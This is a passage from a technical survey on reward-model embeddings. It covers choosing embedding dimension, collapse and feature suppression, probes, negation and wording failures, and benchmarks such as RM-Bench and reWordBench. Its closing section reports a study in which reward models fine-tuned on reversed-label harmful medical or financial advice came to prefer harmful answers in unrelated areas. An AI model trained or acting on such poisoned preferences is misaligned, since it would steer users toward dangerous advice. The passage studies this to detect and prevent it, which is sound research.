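Theory sets limits on the embedding dimension d for particular requirements, but choosing d for a particular dataset requires held-out data. An intermediate dimension can perform best on that data because a larger embedding adds parameters to estimate from the same number of comparisons. The following procedure combines the lessons of these studies.

1. **Decide what the embedding has to support.** If it will serve new users or new criteria, hold out some users or criteria completely. Test accuracy on familiar users says little about how many directions a newcomer might need.

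2. **Split the data by prompt, not by pair.** The same response often appears in several comparisons, and a model can memorise which responses tend to win. Eldagla and colleagues held out whole conversation turns in Community Alignment and whole prompts in their synthetic data. It's also worth checking that chosen and rejected responses have the same formatting, since LoRe's published results suffered from exactly this problem.

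3. **Build nested embeddings.** Start with one wide encoder and keep the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on of its principal components, computed on the training data alone. Separately trained encoders of different widths differ in more than their width, and the results will mix the two effects.

4. **Fit each size properly.** Tune the regularisation again for each d, and start each fit from the solution for the next smaller one. The training objective shouldn't get worse as d increases if the regularisation stays the same. If it does, the optimiser has stopped too early. Random starting points can also hide the effect of d. Eldagla and colleagues found that the starting point alone changed validation accuracy by about 3 points, while the settings they were comparing differed by about 0.1.

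5. **Choose the smallest d that is close to the best.** Compare the log loss on the same validation pairs for every size, and compute the standard error of each difference from the best, treating pairs from the same prompt as one group. If the losses at d = 2, 4, 8 and 16 are 0.611, 0.604, 0.603 and 0.606, and the standard error of the difference between 4 and 8 is 0.002, four coordinates are enough. Log loss is a better criterion than accuracy, because it also changes when the model becomes more or less confident in a preference that it already predicts correctly.

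6. **Plant a preference to test the procedure.** If the curve is flat, add an artificial preference along a known direction and see whether the procedure finds it. Eldagla and colleagues did this with PRISM's embeddings, where the planted preference raised accuracy from 54 to 83 per cent. A procedure that misses a planted preference can't show that the real data contain none of that strength.

7. **Check rare but important cases separately.** Suppose 1 per cent of the pairs depend on whether a response contains a dangerous instruction, and an extra coordinate raises accuracy on those pairs from 50 to 100 per cent. Overall accuracy rises by only half a point, which the fifth step could easily dismiss as noise. If such a group matters, it needs its own test set and its own minimum accuracy, and d has to be large enough to meet both criteria.

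Once d is fixed, the developer should measure the final model on test data that none of these steps used. The validation score for the chosen size slightly overstates the model's performance, because the procedure selected that size for scoring well.

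## Underfitting and collapse

The embedding dimension is only an upper limit on how many dimensions a reward model uses. A model with 4,096 dimensions may use only a handful of them, or use many without representing the quality a developer needs. Five conditions can cause these failures.

Underfitting means the model hasn't learned distinctions that its training labels contain. In complete collapse, all embeddings shrink to a single point. In dimensional collapse, they still differ but span only a few of the available dimensions, such as a line. In class collapse, different examples that share a label get the same embedding. In feature suppression, the model can satisfy the loss with an easy feature, so it never learns a harder one.

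The table shows each condition for four replies to one question. Annotators prefer correct replies to wrong ones. In the healthy embedding, the first coordinate represents correctness and the second represents detail.

| Condition | A: correct, brief | B: correct, detailed | C: wrong, brief | D: wrong, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Underfitting | (0.1, −1) | (0.1, 1) | (−0.1, −1) | (−0.1, 1) |
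| Complete collapse | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Dimensional collapse | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (−2, −2) | (−1, −1) |
| Class collapse | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Feature suppression | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

With the underfitted embedding and head weights of (1, 0), each correct reply scores only 0.2 higher than the other reply in its pair, which gives a preference probability of 0.55. Underfitting usually results from too little training, an encoder that is frozen or too small, or the weak updates that Xie and colleagues found for pairs with similar embeddings. If training for longer or using a larger encoder lowers the loss on both training and held-out pairs, the model was underfitting.

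Complete collapse requires a loss that pulls embeddings together with nothing to push them apart. It is easy to detect, because every coordinate has almost no variance and every preference probability is 0.5.

Dimensional collapse can leave all the replies with distinct embeddings. If the embeddings collapse onto a line that tracks correctness, correct replies still score higher, but no threshold along the line separates brief replies from detailed ones. This collapse often happens because gradient descent favours a few strong directions, and it can be detected by measuring the variance along each direction of the embedding space.

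Class collapse comes from a loss that treats all chosen responses as positives for one another. One can test for this by trying to predict a quality that varies among the chosen responses, such as level of detail, from their embeddings.

Feature suppression can arise in this example if most training pairs compare B with C, because detail alone then predicts the label. Pairs in which this easy feature predicts the wrong label, such as A against D, reveal the problem.

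### Spectrum, effective rank and probes

The first diagnostic is the singular-value spectrum. The developer embeds a few thousand held-out trajectories, computes the covariance matrix of the embeddings and sorts its singular values. Each value is the variance along one direction, so values near zero indicate unused directions.

Effective rank summarises the spectrum in one number. If pᵢ is direction i's share of the total variance, then

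effective rank = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ).

Four directions with equal shares of the variance give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give exp(0.168) = 1.18, so the embedding uses little more than one dimension. Another convention is to compute the shares from the singular values of the centred embeddings, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. The same embeddings then have an effective rank of 2.23, so effective ranks from different papers may not be comparable.

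In the table, the healthy embedding has an effective rank of 2 and the underfitted one 1.06, but the last three all have exactly 1, so effective rank doesn't distinguish between those three. It is also an imperfect guide to quality. *From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 text-embedding models on 11 search datasets. Effective rank predicted search performance better than any other single measure tested, with a rank correlation of 0.47, but a combination of measures reached 0.70.

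A developer can find out which features an embedding contains by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a feature from frozen embeddings. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used probes to test published reward models for six features, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. The harmlessness probe classified 54.5 per cent of test responses correctly with the reward model UltraRM-13B, compared with 78.1 per cent with the chat model Llama-2-13B-Chat. The reward model may not have been trained from this exact chat model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reward-model training.

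Another reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, also scored 54.5 per cent on harmlessness, compared with 68.7 for Gemma-2-2B. Identical scores from unrelated models suggest that each probe gave the same answer for every response. But preference training doesn't always have this effect. A General Preference Model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 90.9 per cent, ten points above the Llama chat model.

A probe can fail even when the feature is still present. Huo and colleagues trained each harmlessness probe for only about 95 steps at a low learning rate, so the probes could have missed a feature stored in a direction with little variance. Rescaling all directions to equal variance before probing reduces this risk, although it also amplifies noise.

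### Why preference loss doesn't protect the space

Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, w the weights of a linear head, and Δ = w · (h⁺ − h⁻) the difference in scores. The gradients of the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(Δ), are

∂L/∂h⁺ = −(1 − σ(Δ)) w and ∂L/∂h⁻ = (1 − σ(Δ)) w.

Both gradients lie along w, and the factor 1 − σ(Δ) changes only their size. The gradient is zero in any direction perpendicular to w, so the loss is the same whether the embeddings vary widely in that direction or not at all.

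Growth in variance along the reward direction w doesn't by itself destroy information. If each embedding could move independently and w stayed fixed, the perpendicular coordinates would keep their starting values. Suppose four directions start with a variance of 1 each, and training raises the variance along w to 97. The shares of total variance become 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and effective rank falls from 4 to 1.18, although the other three directions are unchanged. A low effective rank in a reward model may therefore only mean that variance along w has grown, which is another reason to use probes.

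In a real encoder, all embeddings depend on the same network weights, so an update that raises one response's score also shifts other embeddings. These shifts are often perpendicular to w, and the preference loss does not correct them. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, adds to the problem in long training runs. With a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻³, a weight that receives no gradient from the loss shrinks by 63 per cent in 10,000 steps. At 10⁻⁵, a more typical learning rate for fine-tuning, it shrinks by only 1 per cent.

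The one-line result holds exactly for a fixed linear head. In practice, w changes direction during training, and a neural-network head has a different gradient direction at each point, so preference loss can act on more than one direction. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) found that the effective rank of weight updates fell early in preference tuning, then partly recovered and stabilised, with a few dominant directions and a long tail of weaker ones. These measurements are of weight updates, not embeddings, but they suggest that preference training concentrates on a few directions rather than just one.

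### When a contrastive term helps and when it merges

A contrastive term can push embeddings in many directions, but the result depends on what counts as a positive example. We can compare two InfoNCE losses on the same four replies, with embeddings scaled to length 1 and a temperature of 1. In the first loss, the positive for each reply is the other reply with the same label. In the second, it is a copy of the same reply, as in SimCSE.

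| Positive example | Healthy embedding | Class collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Reply with the same label | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Copy of the same reply | 0.63 | 0.82 |

The first loss rewards the model for erasing the difference between brief and detailed replies, while the second penalises it.

Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of the first result in *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning*. For a broad family of supervised contrastive losses, the best embedding maps every example of a class to the same point and spaces the classes as evenly as possible. With C classes, these points span C − 1 dimensions. If the only classes are "chosen" and "rejected", the best embedding consists of two opposite points on a line. Like the preference loss, such a loss requires only a single direction, but it also removes the others, even though "chosen" describes how a response compared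 with another rather than what kind of response it is.

The goal-conditioned loss of Nath and colleagues avoids merging across prompts, but it can still discard differences within a single prompt because it pulls together all the states of a good response.

Some clustering by label appears even without a set-based loss. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that a language model's hidden states were more similar for responses with the same preference label than for responses with different labels, and that this gap grew in deeper layers. The gap is between averages, so responses with the same label may still vary a great deal.

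### How contrastive training loses directions

The basic explanations come from work on images. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR, a method that matches two altered versions of each image. They found that several of its 128 embedding dimensions had almost no variance, so negatives had prevented complete collapse but not dimensional collapse.

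One cause was strong augmentation, meaning large alterations to the images. In a one-layer linear network, the weights W change at the rate WX, where X is the weighted variance between different images minus the weighted variance between two versions of the same image. In any direction where the second variance is larger, X is negative and the weights shrink towards zero.

Set-based preference losses can easily remove topic from the embedding. They treat different chosen responses as positives, and one may be about cooking and another about tax law. If the negatives answer the same prompt as the anchor, topic varies more between positives than between the anchor and its negatives, so training discards it.

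The other cause was an implicit low-rank bias, which appears in networks with more than one layer even when augmentation is weak. In a two-layer linear network, a direction of strength σ in both layers grows at a rate proportional to σ³. If two equally useful directions start at strengths of 0.1 and 0.2, the stronger one initially grows eight times as fast. If X stayed fixed, the stronger direction would grow without limit before the weaker one had grown by 16 per cent. In real training, the loss flattens before this happens, and the weaker direction stays small.

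Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, traced class collapse to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions, such as those with small weights. They proved that some solutions with minimal training loss separate the subclasses of a class in new data, but the one with the smallest weights does not. In an experiment, they trained a network on 20 broad image categories and tested whether its embeddings distinguished 100 narrower ones. Accuracy on the narrow categories rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the broad ones never dropped.

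Their explanation of feature suppression is similar. When the embedding has too few dimensions, the simplest solution keeps the features that best distinguish the examples, whether or not they matter for the task. Widening the network, and the embedding with it, raised class accuracy from 23.5 to 57.4 per cent on images with an added distracting signal. But they proved that extra dimensions don't help if almost every example has its own irrelevant feature that augmentation leaves intact.

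Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* that a model can ignore important features and still come very close to the optimal InfoNCE loss, because the lowest achievable loss hardly improves beyond about 200 dimensions. The loss therefore gives little warning when this happens. SimCSE on preference data has a similar weakness. In a batch of 16 preference pairs, 30 of a response's 31 negatives answer other prompts, and the model can distinguish them from the response by topic alone. Only the remaining negative, which answers the same prompt, forces the model to represent quality.

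Later work has confirmed dimensional collapse but suggests that it can be reduced or avoided. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) observed it again in SimCLR, and a variant that treats embeddings as probability distributions nearly doubled the number of dominant directions on one image dataset. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary training from random starting weights led to collapse, but training from a suitable starting point did not.

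*Learning to Compress* (2025) trained language models to condense long passages into a few vectors. Collapse was more severe when the training target was the exact text than when it was the original model's full probabilities for each next word. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) studied a different kind of merging, in which two texts get similar embeddings because their token embeddings have similar averages, even though their spreads differ. Contrastively fine-tuned encoders were generally less prone to this than the models they started from.

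Class collapse seems to be rarer in practice than the theory suggests. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of it in training runs of normal length, including for the language model BERT on two text datasets. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in experiments from 2020, the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them was about 10⁻⁴ for handwritten digits but above 1 for the hardest image set. Both papers concern ordinary classifiers. Reward models usually train for only a few passes over varied data, so partial merging is probably a more realistic worry for them than complete collapse.

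### What held-out accuracy can hide

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can hide underfitting. The underfitted embedding in the first table ranks every correct response above every wrong one, although its probabilities barely exceed one half. An average can also hide underfitting on a small group of difficult pairs.

The embeddings with dimensional collapse and class collapse also rank correct replies above wrong ones every time, because fitting the labels requires only one direction. Dong and colleagues measure lost distinctions with embedding loss, which counts only distinctions that affect the current preferences, so it can be zero under class collapse. With feature suppression, accuracy stays high as long as the held-out pairs contain the same shortcut as the training pairs.

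If the whole embedding collapses, accuracy can't be above chance, but part of a model can collapse unnoticed. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines VPL, a method that gives the reward model an extra vector encoding the user's preferences. This vector drifted towards the same uninformative distribution for every user, and replacing it with random noise barely changed the predictions. Such a model can still be accurate if users mostly agree.

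A model can get better at ranking held-out responses while its text generation breaks down. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 to rank sets of four responses by their average log-probability per token. The model put the best response first in 99.5 per cent of unseen sets, yet almost every text it generated repeated the token "textt". Training had shifted the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses by nearly the same vector. In four collapsing runs, this shared shift lowered the log-probabilities of both by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by at most 2.7 on average. Similar failures occurred in 14 of 17 base models trained with this ranking loss, although standard DPO runs did not collapse.

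A reward model's loss doesn't detect a shift shared by all embeddings, because adding one vector to every embedding leaves h⁺ − h⁻ unchanged. Effective rank doesn't change either, because the covariance calculation subtracts the mean. But cosine similarities do change. For example, adding (10, 10) to the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) raises their cosine from 0 to 0.995, so cosine similarity to a prototype would hardly distinguish them. A developer can detect such a shift by comparing the mean embedding before and after training.

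### Remedies

The most direct remedy for underfitting on close pairs is to strengthen their updates. When Xie and colleagues did this with a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a carefully filtered dataset, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs rose from 67.1 to 74.6 per cent. In a separate experiment with Gemma, they instead standardised the scale of each embedding before the score head. Average accuracy stayed the same and reasoning accuracy fell by two points, because standardising the scale doesn't change which pairs are close together.

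Harder negatives help against dimensional collapse but not class collapse. Jiang and colleagues found that moderately hard negatives, together with limits on embedding length, allowed training to reach the evenly spaced solution that their theory predicts. That solution uses 99 dimensions for 100 classes, but only one when the classes are just "chosen" and "rejected". Better optimisation would therefore merge the examples within each of these two classes more completely. Hard negatives are more useful when each trajectory or critique has its own positive example.

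Combining the two kinds of contrastive loss can limit the merging. When Xue and colleagues gave 80 per cent of the weight to a loss based on labels and 20 per cent to one based on altered copies, accuracy on the narrow image categories rose from 26.1 to 41.4 per cent. The best weighting for preference data may be different.

Variance and decorrelation terms act on the spectrum directly. A variance term penalises coordinates that hardly vary, and a decorrelation term penalises coordinates that vary together. In the example of four replies on a line, each coordinate has a variance of 2.5, which would satisfy a typical variance term, but the two coordinates are perfectly correlated, which a decorrelation term would penalise. *Representation Collapse in Machine Translation Through the Lens of Angular Dispersion* (2026) reports better translations after adding a related term that spreads embeddings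 over more directions. However, these terms don't distinguish useful variation from noise, and none of the studies described here tests them in a reward model trained on preferences.

The best evidence for reward models comes from work that keeps a language-model loss during preference training. At each token, the gradient of this loss combines the output vectors of many possible words, so it acts on far more directions than w. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) kept the word-predicting layer of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained it alongside the score head. The table compares this with two alternatives, using 400,000 preference pairs. The text loss used here is the simplest of the three they tried and raises the probability of the chosen response.

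| Training | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Preference loss only | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Preference and text losses | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

Freezing the encoder preserves every pretrained direction, but the model underfits. Adding the text loss improved accuracy slightly on familiar data and more on the two unfamiliar test sets. The text loss may have preserved features that the training labels didn't require, which would explain this pattern, but accuracy alone can't confirm that.

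Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) also measured embeddings in *Joint Reward Modeling*. Their reward model judges edited images, and during training it also learns to write critiques of the edits, using 200,000 examples from GPT-5. Effective rank rose from 46.86 with ranking loss alone to 91.77 with the critique loss added, and accuracy on EditReward-Bench, a test of image-editing judgements, rose from 79.2 to 85.1 per cent. The model doesn't write critiques when scoring, so the extra loss adds no computation at that stage.

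In control experiments, accuracy depended on the content of the text. Training with plain descriptions of the images gave 82.3 per cent accuracy, and training with critiques that GPT-5 wrote without seeing the original scores gave 84.0 per cent. Shuffling the critiques across images lowered accuracy to 68.3 per cent, well below training without text. Yang and colleagues compared effective rank only between the ranking-only and full models, so the higher rank may not have caused the improvement in accuracy. GPT-5's critiques also gave the model information about image quality that the preference labels didn't contain.

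## Safety-relevant differences that the embedding misses

The embedding may miss a safety-relevant distinction if it changes only a few words, appears in only a few training pairs, or concerns only a minority of annotators. For example, removing the word "not" from "You should not take a second dose within four hours" turns a sensible warning into advice that could make someone ill, but leaves the other nine words unchanged.

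If an encoder gives the two sentences almost the same embedding, they get almost the same score. Xie and colleagues found that such close pairs produce weak updates, so training is slow to correct this. The updates are also rare if few training pairs contain such an error, and they move the scores in the wrong direction if most annotators overlook the error.

### When wording and meaning conflict

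The most detailed study of this problem, *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026), concerns political opinions on online platforms where people write statements and vote on those of others. It aims for an embedding in which people agree less with statements that are further from their own text, so that a platform could group like-minded people and predict votes they had not cast. General-purpose text encoders instead place texts close together when they share a topic or vocabulary.

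Blair and colleagues split each embedding into two perpendicular parts. One lies in a small "preference subspace" and carries stance and values. The other carries style and wording, which they call nuisance. Let a be a person's own text, p a statement the person prefers and n one the person likes less. With embeddings of length 1, the difference in cosine similarity is

cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = Δ_S + Δ_T,

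where Δ_S comes from the preference subspace and Δ_T from the nuisance. The ranking is correct whenever the sum is positive, even if stance contributes nothing to it.

Suppose the correct dosage warning serves as the reference text a. With invented but plausible numbers, its similarities to two other sentences might be:

| Sentence | From meaning | From wording | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait at least four hours before taking more." | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
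| "You should take a second dose within four hours." | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Here Δ_S is 0.10 and Δ_T is −0.20, so the dangerous sentence scores higher.

In ordinary data the two parts tend to agree, because people who share a view often share vocabulary. Blair and colleagues collected 11 datasets from deliberation platforms, with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. Where people had voted for or against statements, their approval rate was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the fifth of statements most similar to their own text than for the least similar fifth.

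Each of 875 hard triplets combines a participant's statement with two GPT-4o rewrites to separate stance from wording. One rewrite gives the same opinion in different words, and the other gives the opposite opinion in nearly the same words. In one triplet, the participant says that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. The reversed version changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no" to "a". The encoder sentence-T5-XL gives the reversed version a higher similarity to the original (0.87) than it gives a faithful paraphrase (0.82).

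Four encoders ranked 58 to 65 per cent of the natural triplets correctly, but only 6 to 48 per cent of the hard ones. Three of them did far worse than guessing. Blair and colleagues infer that the success on natural data comes almost entirely from nuisance features. This goes slightly too far, because the reversed statements share much more wording with the original than most real statements do, so wording can outweigh a stance signal that is useful on ordinary pairs. But accuracy on the natural data did not reveal the failure. BGE-large, at 59.2 per cent, was only six points behind sentence-T5-XL on the natural triplets, but 42 points behind on the hard ones.

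### Training on hard negatives

Blair and colleagues then used the same kind of conflict as training data, a method they call decorrelated preference tuning. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five opinions on each of 2,000 political and social issues, and GPT-4o turned a sample of these into 10,000 triplets. The paraphrase is the positive example, and the reversed near-copy is a hard negative. The loss is

−log σ( cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) ).

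A theorem explains why this should help. Suppose a scorer multiplies the nuisance part by a weight λ, so the difference in similarity becomes Δ_S + λΔ_T. Ordinary cosine similarity has λ = 1. The theorem assumes that, among triplets with the same preference parts, Δ_T is on average zero or negative, and negative in at least some cases. Then any λ with 0 ≤ λ < 1 gives a lower expected loss than λ = 1.

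The proof looks at how the expected loss changes with λ. At λ = 0 its slope is the average of −σ(−Δ_S)Δ_T, which is positive because Δ_T tends to be negative. The loss is also convex in λ, so the slope cannot fall as λ grows, and the loss must rise all the way from 0 to 1. In the dosage example:

| λ | Δ_S + λΔ_T | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.744 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.693 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.644 |
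| −1 | 0.30 | 0.554 |

The last row shows the danger of training for too long. The loss keeps falling after λ passes zero, even though the scorer then starts to penalise a sentence just for sharing words with the reference. Blair and colleagues therefore stopped well before convergence, after 46 steps on 750 triplets for sentence-T5-XL. The theorem concerns a fixed embedding and the loss on hard triplets, so experiments were needed to show whether a real encoder would also improve on natural text.

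| Encoder | Natural, before | Natural, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

Training on synthetic texts unrelated to the 11 datasets produced small but consistent gains on natural data. On hard triplets, results depended heavily on the encoder. Even after tuning, BGE-large and all-mpnet-base placed the reversed opinion closer in about two-thirds of cases or more. The same GPT-4o prompt produced the training and test triplets, which could have inflated the gains on hard triplets. But sentence-T5-XL reached 79 to 81 per cent even when the training triplets came from other prompts or from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

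Another experiment varied how much wording each example shared with the original. A hard positive shares little of the original's wording, and an easy one shares nearly all of it. The reverse is true for negatives.

| Training triplets for sentence-T5-XL | Natural | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Hard positive, hard negative | 68.5% | 79.9% |
| Easy positive, hard negative | 66.8% | 78.9% |
| Hard positive, easy negative | 66.0% | 74.1% |
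| Easy positive, easy negative | 64.3% | 71.1% |
| No tuning | 65.2% | 48.3% |

Even easy triplets, which a model could solve from wording alone, raised hard accuracy by 23 points, so any training on stance accounts for much of the improvement. But the easy triplets slightly lowered accuracy on natural text. Hard negatives added more than hard positives, and combining the two worked best on both tests. The form of the loss seems to matter less than the data, since InfoNCE gave 68.6 per cent on natural text and the pairwise loss 68.7. For dosage advice, this suggests training on both the reworded warning and the near-copy without "not".

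### Recovering stance from a frozen encoder

A platform that already has votes on a topic can leave the encoder alone and learn a linear map L instead. Blair and colleagues scored a statement x for the writer of text a by

−‖Lᵀψ(a) − Lᵀψ(x)‖²,

where ψ is the frozen sentence-T5-XL embedding. This is an ideal-point readout, with the projection of the person's own text as the ideal. They fitted one map per dataset with the Bradley-Terry loss. With 20 output coordinates, the maps averaged 77.6 per cent on natural triplets and 81.1 per cent on hard ones, although they had never trained on a hard triplet. The frozen embeddings must therefore have contained the stance already, and cosine similarity gave too much weight to everything else.

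The researchers also changed one feature of the scorer at a time:

| Scorer | Natural | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Distance after one shared linear map | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Nonlinear map | 73.5% | 66.5% |
| Separate maps for person and statement | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Dot product instead of distance | 77.9% | 73.3% |

The three linear scorers are within a point of one another on natural text, so a developer who tested only on that would have no reason to prefer the one that is seven points better on hard triplets. Blair and colleagues suggest that distance helps because an embedding's length carries information about a statement's quality. Their breakdown of the scores makes this doubtful, because the length term on average favoured the reversed statement in nine of the 11 datasets. Distance may instead help because using it in training produces a better map.

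Accuracy rose with the number of output coordinates up to 20 and then levelled off in tests of up to 100. The maps needed about 50 labelled triplets per topic to exceed the tuned encoder's accuracy on natural text. Fitting the maps on the tuned encoder left natural accuracy almost unchanged, at 78.0 per cent, but raised hard accuracy to 87.4 per cent. Blair and colleagues think that a map fitted to ordinary votes relies partly on directions of wording that happen to predict those votes, and that it relies on them less when the encoder is tuned first.

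All of these texts are political opinions, so applying the results to safety judgements is an inference. People express a political stance in many ways and vote on it often, while the safety of a dosage instruction may depend on one word in one training pair. A rank of 20 for opinions on one topic is also weak evidence of how many dimensions an embedding needs to represent safety.

### Do larger encoders already separate such cases?

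These encoders are small, whereas a modern reward model starts from a language model with billions of parameters, and there is good evidence that such models represent negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes how attention moves "not" to the word it modifies, how the model constructs a representation of the negated concept, and how this reaches the last token, where most reward models take their embedding. In image-and-text encoders, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that adding "not" shifts the text embedding by 31 per cent of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. The problem there was how the similarity score used the embedding, which fits the results with linear maps.

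A model can represent a distinction and still not act on it. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent language models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 per cent of cases when a question was negated. For instance, a model asked for something that is not the capital of Spain might still answer "Madrid". *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports a similar weakness in embeddings of text and audio. In the model WAVE-7B, negating a sound moved the embedding only 12 per cent as far as naming a different sound.

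Size alone does not seem to solve the problem either. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding on triplets whose wrong answer was worded much like the anchor. The models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 57.2, 52.3 and 56.4 per cent respectively. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), shared wording misled last-token embeddings more than averaged ones on one of two tests. Blair and colleagues compared 25 encoders, including several recent commercial ones, and none beat sentence-T5-XL. But they used only natural triplets, so their comparison does not show how the larger encoders would handle reversed opinions.

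The reply is probably right that a large language model represents the difference between the two dosage sentences. A trained score head can also use directions in the embedding that have little effect on cosine similarity. Whether it learns to do so depends on the preference data, and only tests of finished reward models can show whether it has.

### Small edits and changes of style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is such a test. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model based on Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, so the probability of preferring the correct answer was 0.5025. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66, higher than the correct one.

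The benchmark contains 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each correct and each wrong response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. A comparison is easy if the correct response has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong response has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model on average in 2024, scored 89.0 per cent on easy comparisons, 74.7 per cent on normal ones and 46.6 per cent on hard ones. On hard comparisons in mathematics it scored only 28.4 per cent. Nemotron-340B-Reward, which is more than 40 times as large, scored 56.1 per cent on hard comparisons but had a slightly lower overall average.

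The same Skywork model scored 95.7 per cent on safety, but the responses in those pairs differ by more than a small edit, since one refuses and the other answers. The refusal is correct when the request is dangerous, and the wrong response comes from an uncensored model that complies. The answer is correct when the request sounds alarming but is harmless. A reward model can tell a refusal from an answer without checking any advice. The dosage sentences are more like the chat pairs, in which a factual error is inserted into a good answer. The model scored 69.5 per cent on those pairs.

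These scores are now history, but RM-Bench is not. *RightDiff* (2026) still uses it for failures that RewardBench rarely exposes.

A good reward model also has to ignore changes that don't matter. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters RewardBench's prompts and responses in 28 ways that should leave the ranking intact, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors or renaming variables in code. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, correct solutions always have the final answer in a box, while wrong ones have it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from above 95 per cent to as low as 73.

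Their remedy was to train the reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. The table shows its accuracy before and after the alterations.

| Category | Standard, original | Standard, altered | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |

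The drop became smaller in every category, but on safety the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate than the standard one both before and after the alterations. Its extra loss draws together texts that mean the same thing but has no term to separate near-copies that mean different things. In the experiments with opinions, hard negatives contributed more than hard positives, so a safety reward model probably needs both.

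Tests from 2026 use more realistic misleading cues. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces 1,000 real chatbot comparisons in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted response. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) takes highly rated agent trajectories and changes a little of the agent's text while keeping the recorded tool calls. The edited version might, for example, follow an outdated constraint.

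Style still affects leading reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how much their scores depend on whether a response is typical of a particular language model. This typicality accounted for about 1 per cent of the variance in reward ranks on average, but 4 to 16 per cent for some language models. The best reward models were no less sensitive to it than an older one. Targeted data can help reward models make safety distinctions. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026), a reward model learned to order responses by how seriously they broke a rule, and most of the gain came from adding pairs that differed in severity.

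### When narrow training data reverse other choices

A reward model that separates good advice from bad can also lose that ability in later training. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues first described it in language models in 2025. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) looked for it in two Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, one based on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3 8B.

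Each model was fine-tuned on 1,000 preference pairs from either medicine or finance, with the labels reversed so that plausible but harmful advice was "chosen". In one pair, both answers correctly say that a feverish two-year-old has had a seizure, but only the rejected one says she must see a doctor that day. A control run used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was chosen.

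The test consisted of 799 new pairs from eight areas of everyday advice. A different language model wrote them, so that the reward models could not rely on the style of the training texts. The table shows how often the harmful answer scored higher.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-based | Qwen-based |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Politeness control | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Harmful medical advice | 87.6% | 91.5% |
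| Harmful financial advice | 97.6% | 95.7% |

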